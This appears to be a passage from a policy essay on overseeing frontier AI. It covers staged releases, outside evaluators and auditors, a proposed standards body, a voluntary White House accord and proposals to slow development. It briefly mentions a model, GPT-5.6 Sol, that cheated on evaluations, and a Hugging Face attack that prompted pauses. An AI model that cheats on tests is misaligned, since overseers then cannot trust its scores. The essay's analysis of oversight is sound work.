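The risk to the public depends heavily on when the company stops the fleet. Suppose a regulator wants to establish that serious accidents happen less than once in a million hours, which takes 3 million hours without an accident. If the true rate is ten times the limit, a fleet that runs for all 3 million hours will have about 30 accidents. If the company stops the whole fleet at the first accident, there will be at most one, probably within the first few hundred thousand hours. Under this rule, the expected number of accidents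 is 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is the true accident rate and T is the planned number of hours. This is below 1 however dangerous the system is.

With 1,000 vehicles running continuously, each extra day before the company stops them adds 24,000 vehicle-hours, or about 0.24 accidents at the higher rate. A staged release therefore needs prompt reporting and someone with the authority to stop the fleet. Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather on the day of the first flooding incident. Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its first reports, and an omission like that can make a staged release fail even when the technology for stopping the cars works.

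The calculation also assumes that one accident does limited harm and that somebody notices it. Neither is certain for a general-purpose model. A single successful cyberattack could affect many people at once, and bad medical advice may never reach the developer's records. For these systems, releasing to a small group of users first limits the number of people exposed but not necessarily the harm. Limited release makes the most sense when engineers have already done a hazard analysis and use the release to find hazards they missed.

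### Evaluators, auditors and a standards body

Several proposals would have outsiders check frontier AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether they keep to their safety practices and commitments. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to have such evaluators. Anthropic has committed to accepting them without waiting for a law, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised to do the same.

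Evaluators who stay inside a company could see much more than METR and Redwood's reviewers could in six days after the Hugging Face attack. They could watch how staff respond to a warning, for example, or notice that a deadline has cut a test short. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and an evaluator the company can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. The 737 MAX showed how checks can weaken when a regulator leaves too much of the checking to the manufacturer.

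Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and companies would be reluctant to show a competitor their unreleased work.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision.

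Later that month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that fails an audit can still release its model.

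Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, calls outside evaluation a critical piece of the puzzle, but she told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She thinks they also need standards of measurement, a way to tell the right people about failed checks, and a rule requiring companies to fix the problems testers find. Without these, she fears a "checkbox exercise". The reply is that evaluators can start before all this exists, and that their experience would help show which standards are needed.

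### Who would write the auditors' criteria

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote, but frontier AI has no comparable rules. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would mainly check whether a company does what it has promised, so the company would in effect write the criteria. These checks would be useful for showing whether safety frameworks describe what companies actually do, but they would not show whether a company that follows its framework is safe.

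A company that writes the criteria can influence the result. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the company could choose whichever way of scoring cheating suited it.

A standards body could settle such questions for everyone. A body made up mainly of the companies it tests would have expertise but might adopt criteria those companies already meet, a problem like the one Leveson saw in earlier software standards. Government experts would be more independent, but there are too few of them. A mixed committee, like those that write aviation standards, would probably be the most trustworthy and the slowest.

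Independent checking would supply only one of the five marks directly. It could help with others if the evaluators published their methods and reported near misses. But an auditor cannot apply a test that researchers have not yet invented, and passing a model on the existing tests may give the public false confidence.

### Slowing AI progress

Some people would rather slow AI development to give researchers more time. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed the frontier needs pacing (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

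A slowdown could make the five marks easier to obtain, though it would not itself supply any of them. Coordination could help even companies that care only about profit, as in the two-company example.

Trump rejects the idea. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports his promise not to hold AI back, and Rubio-Licht writes that his administration does not accept that AI poses the kind of risks the industry describes. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of a model. His example shows that a company can hold back a product on its own, but not that companies will do so when they would lose their position by waiting. Anthropic's policy since February suggests that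 some would not.

There is also the practical objection that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the less careful companies may end up ahead. Amodei's proposal includes international cooperation for this reason, but Rubio-Licht expects Chinese laboratories to be hard to persuade.

Even if AI progress slowed considerably, standards committees would still fall behind unless they also worked faster. At its recent pace, the time horizon grows about 550-fold in the 41 months that the European standard on quality management took. At half that pace, it would still grow about 24-fold. Because this growth depends only on how many times the horizon doubles while a committee works, halving the time it takes to write a standard would help as much as halving the pace of AI. Governments and companies could try to speed up standards work with more money and staff, which would not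 require an agreement with China.

A slowdown in frontier AI development would change little for learned components in aircraft, because the technology ED-324 covers has been familiar for years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, adoption in such fields is already slow.

Extra time would not necessarily go into assurance either. A company that agrees to release its next model six months later could spend those months making it more capable. The pauses of 2026 suggest a better design. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI checked each job before letting it resume, so its engineers had to improve security to get back to work. A slowdown gives a company a reason to do the safety work if it ends when the company has shown something specific, rather than on a fixed date.

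A condition for ending a pause has to be one that a company can meet. Engineers can show that a training environment has no open route to the internet, but they cannot yet show that a general-purpose model will behave safely in every use. A pause that lasted until they could might never end, and a company or government under pressure would then probably weaken the condition, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.
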